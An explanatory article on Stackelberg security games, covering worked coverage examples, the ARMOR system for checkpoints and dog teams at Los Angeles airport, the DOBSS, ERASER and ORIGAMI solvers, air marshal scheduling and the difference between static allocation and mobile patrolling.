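# Security games in use: how they allocate guards, and how static allocation differs from mobile patrolling

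## Protecting many targets with few guards: the basic game and its terms

Security games are mathematical models of a contest between an agency with many places to protect and an attacker who will choose one of them. The agency has too few guards to cover every place, and the attacker may watch for weeks before acting. Solving the game gives the agency the probability with which to guard each place. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have placed road checkpoints this way since August 2007. *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, by An and Tambe, lists the systems that followed for air marshals, Coast Guard boats, ticket inspectors on the Los Angeles Metro and rangers in wildlife reserves. Some of these systems post a guard to one place for the whole shift. Others send the guard along a route, so the model also has to include distance, timing and the chance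 that the attacker sees the guard pass.

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace one line of the mathematics back to the arms control problems of the 1960s, in which an inspector who can make only a few visits tries to catch a party tempted to cheat. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits Michael Maschler with first letting the inspector commit to a randomised schedule in advance, in 1966. Models of moving patrols owe more to search games, in which one player looks for another who hides. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) cites these games as the motive for the patrolling game that Steve Alpern and colleagues proposed in 2011.

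### Why routines fail, and even-handed lotteries too

A fixed routine is easy to schedule, but attackers can learn it. If the same two roads have checkpoints every Monday, anyone who parks nearby for a few Mondays knows which roads are open. The agency therefore has to vary its postings. In *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) give two reasons not to leave this to a duty officer. People are poor at producing random sequences and slip into patterns without noticing, and the schedule for a transport network is too large to write by hand, even without randomization.

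Choosing targets at random with equal probability makes guards unpredictable, but it assigns as many guard-hours to a quiet terminal as to a crowded one. Weighting the choice by the value of each target is better, though an attacker who knows the weights can still look for the best opening. Weighting by past incidents, as police usually do, is worse against an attacker who plans. Jain and colleagues write that an intelligent attacker "will always be one step ahead" of a policy built on the historical record.

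All of these schemes ignore how the attacker will respond. Game theorists use the Stackelberg game to model a contest in which one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg and was first used to study competition between two firms. In the security version, the agency leads by choosing a policy, and the attacker follows.

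Leading can be an advantage, even though the follower can observe the leader's strategy before responding. An and Tambe show why with a small example. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

Suppose both sides move at once. Row a gives the leader a higher payoff than row b whatever the follower does, so the follower expects a and answers with c, and the leader gets 3. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. If the leader can instead commit to b visibly and permanently, the follower's best answer is d, and the leader gets 4. Committing to toss a fair coin between a and b is better still. The follower then averages 1 from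 d and only 0.5 from c, so it plays d and the leader averages 4.5. The leader can raise the share of a to two thirds, where the follower becomes indifferent between c and d, for an average of almost 4.67.

The leader can stick to a policy that would be a mistake if the other side had already moved. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives this as a main attraction of the leader-follower form for security, where the defender has to choose an action every day and an observer can learn the pattern. The leader has to commit to a random mixture of actions, though. Jain and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where a player who must announce a single throw is certain to lose, while committing to a mixture never leaves the leader worse off in equilibrium. The attacker also needs to know less, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) observe in *Stackelberg vs. Nash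 in Security Games*. To respond well, he needs to know how often the defender chooses each action, whereas in a simultaneous-move game he would have to know what the defender values.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The two players are the *defender* (the agency) and the *attacker*. A *target* is anything the attacker can hit and the defender can protect, such as a terminal, flight, pier or patch of forest. A *resource* is one unit of protection, such as a checkpoint, dog team, marshal or boat. A *pure strategy* for the defender is one complete assignment of all the resources. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over such assignments, and the defender draws each day's assignment from it. The attacker's pure strategies are the targets.

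Each target has four payoffs: one each for the defender and the attacker if the attacked target is guarded, and one each if it is not. The contest is a *security game* if a guard at the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and if the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether it was guarded. For example, if a bomb goes off at terminal 1, the loss is the same whether the police were at terminal 2 or terminal 3.

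The second rule does a great deal of work. It allows the analyst to forget the full assignments and keep one number per target, the *coverage probability* c, which is the chance that the target has protection when the attack comes. Either player's expected payoff from an attack on target t is then

U(t) = c · U(covered) + (1 − c) · U(uncovered),

with that player's own two payoffs filled in. The saving is enormous. According to Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to place 10 guards on 100 targets. The coverage description needs 100 numbers.

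Nearly all work on security games uses the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* as its solution. The attacker knows the coverage probabilities and hits the target with the highest expected payoff for him. If several targets tie, he picks the one the defender would prefer. The defender anticipates these choices and picks the coverage that leaves her best off. The attacker has no need to randomise, since an average over several targets can never be worth more to him than the best of them.

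### Four targets, two guards

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with four targets and two guards, each of whom can protect any one target. The units are arbitrary.

| Target | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
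| 4 | −10 | −2 | 10 | −5 |

Target 4 matters most to both sides. Their interests are not exactly opposed, however, because when an attack on target 2 is foiled, the attacker loses 4 and the defender still loses 1.

If the guards' positions are fixed, the defender does best to guard targets 3 and 4. The attacker sees this, attacks target 2 and gains 2, and the defender loses 2. With any other fixed pair, she would lose 3 or 10.

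Now let the guards rotate evenly, so that every target has coverage 1/2. The attacker works out what each target is worth to him:

- target 1: ½ · (−1) + ½ · 1 = 0
- target 2: ½ · (−4) + ½ · 2 = −1
- target 3: ½ · (−4) + ½ · 4 = 0
- target 4: ½ · (−5) + ½ · 10 = 2.5

The attacker chooses target 4, where the defender's expected payoff is ½ · (−2) + ½ · (−10) = −6. Assigning the guards evenly at random therefore gives the defender three times the expected loss of keeping them at the right two targets.

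Weighting coverage by value avoids most of the loss. Suppose the defender allocates guards in proportion to her losses at unguarded targets, which are 1, 2, 3 and 10. Target 4 then gets a permanent guard, and the other guard divides the time between targets 1, 2 and 3 in shares of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The attacker's best choice becomes target 1, where his expected payoff is 2/3 and the defender's expected loss is 5/6, or about 0.83. She guards target 4 more than she needs to, since an attacker would avoid it at considerably lower coverage.

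The equilibrium comes from a procedure that can be done by hand. Start with no guards anywhere, when the attacker would choose target 4 for its payoff of 10. Add coverage there until it is worth no more to him than target 3, which pays 4. Then add coverage to both together until they are worth only 2, bring in target 2, lower all three to 1, bring in target 1, and continue with all four until the two guards are used up. That happens at coverage 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which adds up to 2. The attacker's expected payoffs are now level:

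- target 1: ½ · (−1) + ½ · 1 = 0
- target 2: ⅓ · (−4) + ⅔ · 2 = 0
- target 3: ½ · (−4) + ½ · 4 = 0
- target 4: ⅔ · (−5) + ⅓ · 10 = 0

The defender would lose 0.5 from an attack on target 1, 1.67 on target 2, 1.5 on target 3 and 4.67 on target 4. Under the tie-breaking rule the attacker chooses target 1, so she loses 0.5. She cannot reduce this loss. If she covered target 1 more, she would have to cover another target less, and the attacker would switch to that one. If she drew him to target 2 or target 4 instead, she would lose at least 1 or 2 respectively, even when the guard stopped him. If she covered target 3 enough to make her loss there small, he would attack elsewhere.

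An attacker has no reason to break ties in the defender's favour. The usual defence of the tie-breaking rule, which Korzhyk and colleagues give, is that the defender can turn the tie into a strict preference with almost no extra loss. Here she could move 0.03 of coverage from target 1 to the other three, 0.01 to each. Target 1 is then worth 0.06 to the attacker, the others are worth less than zero, and the defender's loss rises from 0.5 to 0.53. Whether real guards and observers are precise enough for such margins is a later dispute.

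How much optimised coverage improves on uniform coverage, which protects every target with equal probability, depends on how unequal the targets are. With four identical targets, uniform coverage would be best. In an illustrative game in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), optimised coverage reduced the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with uniform coverage and by about 90% compared with no coverage.

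Coverage probabilities have to be turned back into daily postings, and in this example rolling one ordinary die is enough. On a 1 or 2, the guards go to targets 1 and 3; on a 3, to targets 1 and 4; on a 4 or 5, to targets 2 and 4; and on a 6, to targets 3 and 4. This covers targets 1 to 4 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Coverage probabilities are *implementable* if some lottery of this kind over feasible assignments produces them. When any guard can go to any target, every set of coverage probabilities that adds up to no more than the number of guards is implementable. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) relies on the same fact for its defence drones.

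The guarantee fails once guards must choose among fixed sets of targets. Sinha and colleagues alter their example so that each guard protects two targets at a time, but one guard can take only the pairs 1–2 or 3–4 and the other only 1–4 or 2–3. Whichever pairs they take, the guards overlap on one target and leave another uncovered, so they can never protect all four. A set of targets that one resource covers in a single assignment is called a *schedule*, and schedules are the main complication in assigning air marshals to flights.

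### Posting guards and moving them

Everything so far assumes that the attacker does not know the day's draw. He can know that target 4 is guarded two days in three, but not whether it is guarded today. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) argues that if the attacker saw each posting before choosing, the defender's result would be an average of the results of the fixed postings, which cannot be better than the best of them. In the die example, an attacker who could see the guards would hit target 4 on a 1 or 2, target 3 on a 3, 4 or 5, and target 2 on a 6, and the defender would lose 10, 3 and 2 respectively. The lottery loses 0.5 on average against an attacker who knows only the frequencies, but about 5.17 against one who sees the day's posting. Against the second attacker, the defender would do better to keep the guards at targets 3 and 4 permanently.

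Three questions separate a game of this kind, *static allocation*, from *mobile patrolling*.

| | Static allocation | Mobile patrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Can a resource be in several places during one round? | No. It keeps one target, or one fixed set of targets, throughout. | Yes, one after another, as travel allows. |
| Does timing matter? | No. The attacker chooses only a target. | Yes. Travel times and the order of visits count, and often the moment and length of the attack. |
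| What does the attacker see? | The probabilities, but not today's posting. | The probabilities, and in many versions the guard's current position. |

A made-up case shows why the answers matter. One boat guards two piers ten minutes apart and shuttles between them without stopping, so it reaches each pier every 20 minutes. A static model would record coverage of 1/2 for both piers because the boat divides its time equally between them. The boat foils an attack if it arrives before the attack ends. If an attack takes 25 minutes, the boat always arrives in time. If an attack takes 15 minutes and begins at a random moment, the boat arrives in time in three cases out of four. If the attacker can see the boat and starts a 15-minute attack as it leaves, the boat never arrives in time. A pier's actual protection may therefore be 0, 3/4 or 1, but the static model records 1/2 in all three cases.

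*Computing Time-Dependent Policies for Patrolling Games with Mobile Targets* (Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of model, both new at the time. In what it calls security games, the attacker knows the defender's strategy but cannot react to the current allocation. In *patrolling games*, the attacker watches the guard move and then starts an attack that takes some time, which the guard tries to interrupt. *Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) points out that in every system then in use, the modelled attacker knew how likely each target was to be covered but nothing about the sequence of the defender's moves, even though some patrols, such as those of Coast Guard boats, are in plain view.

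A guard can move without the attacker seeing where he is. *On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games* (Kira, Kamiyama and colleagues, 2019) models a guard who walks through a building while an intruder tries to reach his goal with as little exposure to the guard as possible. It covers three cases, which differ in what the intruder knows. If he knows the exact route, the defender's best choice comes from a linear program in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. If he knows only the probabilities of the routes, an ordinary linear program is enough, and general-purpose software solves those well. If he can see the guard's position at every step and change course, the program becomes bilinear, meaning that unknowns are multiplied by one another, and a solver can get stuck at an answer that is better only than those close to it. Planning for a guard who moves unseen can therefore take fairly little computation,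 while planning for one the attacker can watch is harder and has its own literature.

The word "patrol" does not reliably indicate which model is in use. Dog teams patrol the terminals at Los Angeles airport, but the game behind their roster assigns each team to a terminal and does not model its route inside, so it is static allocation.

A security game can be static even when something in it moves. An air marshal's assignment to a flight is static because the payoffs depend on whether the marshal is on board, not on where the aircraft is. Targets that move relative to their guards are a separate complication. Bošanský and colleagues study ships that cross pirate waters on a timetable known to both sides, and find that a patrol rule that changes with the time is generally more effective than one that stays the same at every hour. In *Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources*,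 Fang, Jiang and Tambe model ferries protected by escort boats. The attacker can strike at any point of a crossing, so both players choose from a continuum of moments instead of a short list of places.

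## Checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles airport, from 2007

Before 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport ran one vehicle checkpoint a day on the roads into the airport. It stayed in the same place all day, and officers moved it from road to road in a fixed, repeating order. According to Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, the order took no account of which parts of the airport mattered most. Jain and colleagues found some random changes in the old schedules, but no road had the checkpoint two days in a row. Anyone who saw it on a road on Monday could therefore predict that the same road would have no checkpoint on Tuesday.

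Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, was also associate director of a centre for research on terrorism at the University of Southern California. Security Management's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008) reports that he thought research by Milind Tambe's group at the university applied directly to the airport's problem. The group adapted its software for the police and named it ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). The police began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for bomb-sniffing dog teams that November. They kept it after a six-month trial, and *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that they went on using it for ten years.

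### Roads, terminals and types of attacker

Checkpoints and dog teams are two of the airport's layers of security, along with road patrols, passenger screening and bag checks. The police wanted to know which inbound roads should have a checkpoint at a given hour, and which of the eight terminals should have a dog team. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues model both questions as games with the same structure.

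In the checkpoint game, a pure strategy for the police is a set of roads on which to place checkpoints. With two checkpoints and five roads, there are ten such sets. The attacker picks one road or stays away. The payoffs depend on the chance that a checkpoint on that road would catch him and on the damage he could do. The chance of catching him falls as traffic gets heavier, and the possible damage is greater on roads that lead to more valuable targets. The two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites, because an attacker who gets caught may still gain publicity.

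The police and their security experts supplied the payoffs as formulas that combine passenger loads, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attack would bring. ARMOR applied these formulas to each day's conditions, so officers did not have to enter new values for every roster. The formulas are confidential, though Perrault and colleagues write that the values were ultimately tied to the number of people an attack could kill. The attacker's payoffs are the weakest input. Jain and colleagues remark that they would ideally come from attackers, but the model has to rely on what experts believe attackers want.

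One set of attacker payoffs was not enough, because the police did not know whether they would face a well-financed terrorist, a smuggler or a petty criminal, who differ in what they want and what they can do. ARMOR therefore used a *Bayesian* Stackelberg game, in which the attacker belongs to one of several types, each with its own payoffs. The police know only how likely each type is. They might, for instance, put the chance of a serious, well-funded attacker at 20% and of an amateur at 80%. They need a single mixed strategy that does best on average over all the types. The police wanted the model to include at least four types.

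Passenger numbers change through the day, so ARMOR built a separate game for each time slot. The largest game was for the dog teams, with 784 police actions and 8 actions for each attacker type. Pita and colleagues describe those 8 as an attack on each of eight terminals, while Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, describe them as an attack on each of seven terminals and the option of not attacking.

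### From probabilities to a roster

Solving the game gives a probability for every combination of postings. In an example from Pita and colleagues, there are two checkpoints to place among three sites, A, B and C, of which C has little value. The solver might give a probability of 70% to A and B, 15% to A and C, and 15% to B and C. Sites A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C has one 30% of the time. For each slot, the software draws one combination with these probabilities and enters it in a spreadsheet. The university's engineering school, USC Viterbi, described the interface as a blank schedule with a button labelled "randomize".

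Officers could override the schedule to act on information the model lacked, such as a tip about one road. They could force a checkpoint at a particular time, forbid one, or require at least one within a group of time slots. If an officer forbids C in the example, all the probability moves to A and B. Doing that once does little harm, but if it became a habit, C would always be open and an observer would notice. ARMOR therefore warned users who forced a combination with a very low probability or forbade one with a very high probability, but left the decision to them. Subtler effects of overrides on the computed strategy remained an unsolved problem.

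Taylor and colleagues found that users had not chosen to change the recommended schedules, and took this as a sign of confidence. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues argue in *Security Applications* that the option to change them was still important to include, because security staff are unlikely to adopt a system that leaves them no room to adapt.

Officers disliked the first dog rosters because they specified the patrols too closely. They preferred a looser roster that let them respond to whatever was happening in the terminal. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reports that officers also lost much of their discretion over which cars to search, so airport employees, who were not used to being searched, had their cars searched more often. James Butts, who directed the airport police, told officers the system would make them more professional, and said they were enthusiastic about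 it.

### Why walking dogs count as static

The looser roster also suits ARMOR's model, which treats all dog teams as alike. In each time slot, the model can assign a team to any one terminal, with no sequence of stops to plan. The handler decides whether the dog works at the check-in desks or the gates. The payoffs have to account for any difference in how well a team covers its terminal.

The model also leaves out movement between time slots. It treats each slot as a separate game, so a dog team takes no time to walk from one terminal to the next. Checkpoints, which moved during the day under ARMOR, also change location instantly in the model. This simplification is harmless if the walk is short compared with the slot and the attacker has to choose a terminal before he knows the day's roster. It would fail against an attacker who watched the dog leave a terminal and then attacked there.

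### How DOBSS computes the probabilities

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) describes ARMOR's solver, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). Solving the game is NP-hard when there are several attacker types, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. DOBSS expresses the whole game as one optimisation problem that ordinary software can handle.

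The main unknowns are the police's probabilities x(i), one for each action i. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For each attacker type k, DOBSS also has to find his reply. It uses a set of switches qₖ(j), one per target, of which exactly one is 1 (the target he attacks) and the rest are 0. A single reply per type is enough, since an attacker gains nothing by randomising. The quantity to maximise is the police's average payoff,

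Σₖ Σᵢ Σⱼ pₖ · Rₖ(i, j) · x(i) · qₖ(j),

where pₖ is the probability of type k and Rₖ(i, j) is the police's payoff when they take action i and he attacks target j.

This is not yet a game, because nothing makes the attacker act in his own interest. In the small table of the previous section, the maximisation would pair row a with column d and report 5 for the leader, although a follower who faces a prefers c. One more condition prevents that, for every type k and every target j:

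0 ≤ aₖ − Σᵢ Cₖ(i, j) · x(i) ≤ (1 − qₖ(j)) · M

Here Cₖ(i, j) is the attacker's payoff, so the sum is target j's average value to him. M is a very large constant, hence the term "big-M constraint", and aₖ is another unknown. The left-hand inequality makes aₖ at least as large as the value of every target. For the targets he doesn't attack, the right-hand side is M, which is too large to restrict anything. For the target he attacks, the switch is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so aₖ must equal that target's value. The attacked target is therefore worth at least as much to him as any other.

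In the small table, if the leader always plays a, the follower gets 1 from c and 0 from d. A reply of d would need aₖ = 0, but c requires aₖ to be at least 1, so the false solution is ruled out. If two targets are equally good for the attacker, both satisfy the condition, and maximising the police's payoff selects the one that is better for the police. This is the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

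One difficulty is left. The objective multiplies x by q, and products of unknowns make the problem much harder to solve. DOBSS replaces each product with a single new unknown, zₖ(i, j) = x(i) · qₖ(j). For each type these form a table with police actions as rows and targets as columns. The type attacks only one target, so one column holds the police's probabilities and the others hold zeros. A few linear conditions enforce this:

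- the entries of each table add up to 1;
- the column whose switch is 1 adds up to 1;
- each row adds up to the same number in every type's table.

The last condition means that the police play the same mixture against all types, because they cannot tell which one they face. In the big-M constraint, the row totals replace x(i). The objective is now a weighted sum of the z's, and Paruchuri and colleagues prove that the new problem has the same best value as the old one. For the small table, the best commitment puts 2/3 and 1/3 in column d and zeros in column c. The leader's payoff is 5 · ⅔ + 4 · ⅓, or about 4.67, as before.

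DOBSS's remaining advantage is that it avoids the *Harsanyi transformation*, which earlier methods applied first. This step merges all the types into one attacker, whose actions are plans covering every type, such as "attack terminal 3 if type 1, terminal 5 if type 2" and so on. With four types and eight actions each, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 plans, so the dog game would need a payoff table of 784 by 4,096, about 3.2 million cells. Keeping the types separate takes four tables of 784 by 8, about 25,000 cells in total. The leading exact method, multiple-LPs, solved a separate linear program for each of the 4,096 plans and kept the best answer.

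Keeping the tables separate does not change the answer, because the types choose independently. If a plan is best for the merged attacker, each part must be best for its own type, since otherwise changing that part alone would improve the plan. The 4,096 combinations of replies still exist in DOBSS, and in the worst case the software would have to go through all of them. It usually avoids this by branch and bound, which fixes some of the switches, computes the best score still possible with the others open, and discards every combination that shares those fixed switches if that score cannot beat an answer it already has.

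Pita and colleagues timed DOBSS and multiple-LPs on seven games from one week of dog rosters, each with 784 police actions and 8 attacker actions per type, and stopped any run after 20 minutes. DOBSS solved the games with all four types within 80 seconds, while multiple-LPs finished only with one or two types. Paruchuri and colleagues found a similar gap in random games in which a guard patrols houses and a robber picks one to rob. With three houses, multiple-LPs could solve games with at most seven robber types in half an hour, while DOBSS solved games with fourteen in under 10 seconds. ASAP, an approximate method, was faster than multiple-LPs but sometimes wrongly reported that a game had no solution, in up to a fifth of the seven-house games.

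DOBSS's speed advantage over multiple-LPs comes from games with several attacker types. Jain and colleagues timed both solvers on random games. With ten targets, one guard and four types, DOBSS needed about half a second and multiple-LPs nearly an hour and a half. With 15 targets, five guards and a single type, DOBSS took 11.7 seconds and multiple-LPs 3.1. Both methods list every combination of postings, which grows quickly with the number of guards. The group's next solver, which Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues describe in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, kept one row per target instead and solved the same single-type games in 0.04 seconds.

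### Scores against a uniform lottery

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog rosters with a uniform lottery over the terminals. These are their results for a Friday:

| Dog teams | Placed by | Police score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Uniform lottery | −1.47 |
| 3 | ARMOR | 1.37 |
| 5 | ARMOR | 3.50 |
| 6 | ARMOR | 4.50 |

The researchers scored each roster using the model's own payoffs, calculating where the model's attacker would strike and what the police would then receive on average. DOBSS searches all the mixtures of postings, including the uniform lottery, for the one that maximizes this score. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR therefore could not have scored lower than the uniform lottery, and the experiment could only show how much higher it scored. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, as adding 2 to every police payoff would make all four scores positive and leave the rosters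 unchanged. The more informative result is that three well-placed teams scored higher than six placed evenly. For these payoffs, placement mattered more than doubling the number of dogs, though this result is only as reliable as the experts' estimates.

For checkpoints, the researchers used two sample attacker types because the real number was secret. With one checkpoint and the first type appearing 10% of the time, ARMOR scored −1.72 and the uniform lottery −2.11. With two or three checkpoints, attackers of the second type preferred to stay away, so the two methods tied when only that type appeared.

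A simulation by Jain and colleagues tested the old police routine more directly. Police could put one checkpoint on any of five roads, target values were random numbers from 1 to 10, and the attacker watched for up to 100 days, looking for repeated sequences. On average, the simulated police did better with the game's probabilities than with a fixed cycle of roads or a random choice that never used the same road two days running. Because the attacker had to learn from what he saw, the comparison tests the harm done by a pattern in the choice of roads, which the dog scores do not.

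Researchers have tested how much the schedules depend on the experts' guesses. Pita and colleagues varied the shares of the two checkpoint attacker types from 10% to 90% and found that the probabilities for placing two checkpoints did not change. Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's loss from every successful attack. The strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. They warn that games of this kind can be quite sensitive to errors in the payoffs, and that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily. These few stable cases are therefore only limited evidence that the schedules hold up when the guesses are wrong.

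The same group tested the method on people. Volunteers played a game about pirates guarding treasure, designed to resemble an attack on an airport terminal, and were paid according to how well they did. Some saw the pirates' strategy perfectly, some only in part and some not at all. ARMOR's strategy earned more for the defender than the uniform lottery in every condition, often by a wide margin. The volunteers were not terrorists, but they could make mistakes that the model's attacker never makes, and ARMOR's strategy kept its advantage despite those mistakes. Strategies designed to exploit the mistakes did even better.

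### What the police saw

Pita and colleagues also looked at where the checkpoints went during one fixed shift over two weeks.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 33% | 5% | 33% | 0% | 29% |
| Week 2 | 19% | 24% | 24% | 14% | 19% |

The researchers point out that the sites were used unevenly and that the pattern changed from one week to the next. Someone who watched the first week would have expected site 4 to stay empty, but in the second week it had a checkpoint one time in seven. But the percentages are consistent with 21 postings a week, which is too few to tell whether the sites were getting the shares the solver intended.

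By January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. That month they found firearms in seven stops, one of which yielded 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Jain and colleagues also compared the violations found in 2008 with those from the 15 months before ARMOR. Drug offences, for example, rose from 4 to 30. But a larger security budget also paid for several checkpoints at a time instead of one, which could by itself explain a large rise. Most people who carry a gun or drugs past a checkpoint are not planning to attack the airport, so the figures are also weak evidence about the attackers in the model.

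The police told the researchers that ARMOR had cut routine scheduling work and replaced a practice of alternating checkpoints, under which a site active one day was inactive the next. Butts said that it "makes travelers safer", and Southers told a congressional committee in 2008 that the airport was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. Both had a stake in the project, but they also knew the airport's defences better than any outside researcher could.

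Nobody ran a controlled trial. Jain and colleagues explain that a trial would have required switching between the old and new methods for six months to a year, with passenger numbers, world politics and the attackers all staying the same. An attacker watching the airport during the trial would also have responded to the mixture of the two methods instead of to either one. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues add the ethical objection that on some days the police would knowingly have used the schedule they believed was weaker.

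## Air marshals and airport duties, from 2009: allocation under schedules

DOBSS could solve the Los Angeles dog game because the police had only 784 possible actions. The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed undercover officers on commercial flights, has a far larger problem. US airlines fly about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day, and the marshals can board only a fraction of them. Tambe's group built the service a scheduling program called IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling). Pita and colleagues report that the service began a pilot program in October 2009 after an extensive internal review.

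DOBSS, the method ARMOR uses, breaks down at this scale because it needs one row for every complete assignment of the guards. With 1,000 flights and 20 marshals, there are about 10⁴¹ assignments even if each marshal takes only one flight, too many for any computer to store (Tambe, *Game Theory and Security*, 2022). DOBSS also fails on much smaller problems. In Kiekintveld and colleagues' 2009 paper on massive games, it ran out of memory on random games with five guards and more than about 20 targets.

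### Tours as sets of flights

IRIS treats each flight as a target and each marshal as a resource. Marshals have to return home, so IRIS assigns them to tours, which the model represents as schedules, or sets of flights covered together. Ordóñez and colleagues explain that the service supplies the list of legal tours, which must allow time to board, fly and disembark. Each field office is a separate type of resource, since marshals based in Los Angeles can take only tours that leave from Los Angeles. IRIS handled the international flights, with one outbound and one return flight per tour.

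The model is static, even though a marshal may cross an ocean twice on one tour. Travel affects only the list of possible tours, and the game itself does not represent time or the marshals' positions. This does no harm as long as the attacker cannot recognise the marshals. If he spotted one on an outbound flight, he would know that the return flight was also guarded and that this marshal was on none of the other flights. Coverage probabilities do not include this information. The assumption that the attacker cannot recognise guards is easier to accept for marshals, who travel under cover, than for a marked patrol boat.

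The game needs four payoffs for each flight. A test on one week of real data had 2,571 valid flights, so users would have had to enter 10,284 numbers. IRIS instead asks them to rate attributes of flights under the headings of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and combines the ratings into a value for each flight. This took 114 inputs in the same test, and the number does not grow with the number of flights. Users can still change the payoffs of a single flight, for instance after a specific warning. However, a bad rating for one attribute affects every flight that has it.

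After computing its probabilities, IRIS draws one schedule from them and shows it to the planner, who can accept it, edit it or draw again. Ordóñez and colleagues write that planners rarely draw again. This is good, because a planner who redraws until the schedule looks right is no longer using the computed probabilities. Tambe reports that IRIS did better than an expert human scheduler over a six-month evaluation.

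### One number per flight

The coverage description from the basic game, also called the *compact form*, avoids the 10⁴¹ rows because it needs only one probability per target.

The first program to use it was ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources). It closely resembles DOBSS, with coverage probabilities in place of the probabilities of whole assignments. Its unknowns are the coverage c(t) of each target, a switch a(t) that is 1 for the attacked target and 0 for the rest, the defender's payoff d and the attacker's payoff k. It maximises d under these conditions, where m is the number of guards and Z is a very large constant:

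- each c(t) lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most m;
- exactly one switch is 1;
- d − U_d(t) ≤ (1 − a(t)) · Z for every target t;
- 0 ≤ k − U_a(t) ≤ (1 − a(t)) · Z for every target t.

U_d(t) and U_a(t) are the defender's and attacker's expected payoffs from an attack on t. The last condition, also used in DOBSS, makes the attacker act in his own interest. The condition above it keeps d from exceeding the defender's expected payoff at the attacked target and has no effect at the others. No unknowns multiply one another, because each expected payoff is a linear function of c(t). For the earlier game with four targets and two guards, the solution matches the coverage found by hand.

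The hand procedure has its own program, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference). Suppose the defender wants every target to be worth at most x to the attacker. A target whose unguarded payoff is above x then needs coverage of

c(t) = (U_a(uncovered) − x) / (U_a(uncovered) − U_a(covered)).

Target 4 in the earlier game gives the attacker 10 without a guard and −5 with one, so lowering the attacker's expected payoff there to 0 takes coverage of 10/15, the 2/3 found by hand. ORIGAMI lowers x step by step until the guards run out or some target reaches coverage 1. It stops in the second case because the attacker can always get that target's guarded payoff, so x cannot go below it.

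ORIGAMI sets the coverage without using the defender's payoffs, even when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. This works because extra coverage always helps the defender at the attacked target. Minimizing the attacker's best payoff creates the largest possible set of equally attractive targets, each with as much coverage as it can have while staying in that set. The defender's payoffs then determine only which of the tied targets the attacker picks.

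The 2009 paper timed the programs on random games:

| Game | DOBSS | ERASER | ORIGAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 targets, 5 guards | 4.68 minutes | 0.002 seconds | not timed |
| 3,000 targets, 25 guards | out of memory | 13.3 minutes | seconds |
| 1,000,000 targets, 10,000 guards | not tried | not tried | 1.51 hours |

### Coverage that no lottery can produce

ERASER and ORIGAMI assume that any guard can go to any target, so any coverage plan within the number of guards can be carried out. This assumption fails when marshals must fly tours. The 2009 paper's example has one marshal, three flights and two legal tours, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Suppose the service wants a marshal on flight 1 half the time, on flight 3 half the time, and never on flight 2. The probabilities add up to one marshal, so ERASER would allow this plan, but both tours include flight 2. If the marshal takes {1, 2} with probability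 p and {2, 3} with probability q, the three flights have coverage p, p + q and q. Covering flights 1 and 3 half the time each therefore means covering flight 2 all the time.

The extra coverage on flight 2 can hurt the defender. In an example with made-up payoffs, the attacker gains 1 from attacking an unguarded flight and loses 1 from attacking a guarded one. The defender loses 10 if the attacker hits flight 1 or 3 without a marshal on board, 1 if he hits flight 2 without one, and nothing if a marshal is there. A marshal who could take single flights would spend a third of the time on each. The attacker would then be indifferent between the flights, the tie-breaking rule would have him attack flight 2, and the defender's expected loss would be 2/3. With the two tours, flight 2 is always the best-guarded flight, so if the marshal flies at all, the attacker chooses flight 1 or 3, and the defender's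 expected loss is at least 5.

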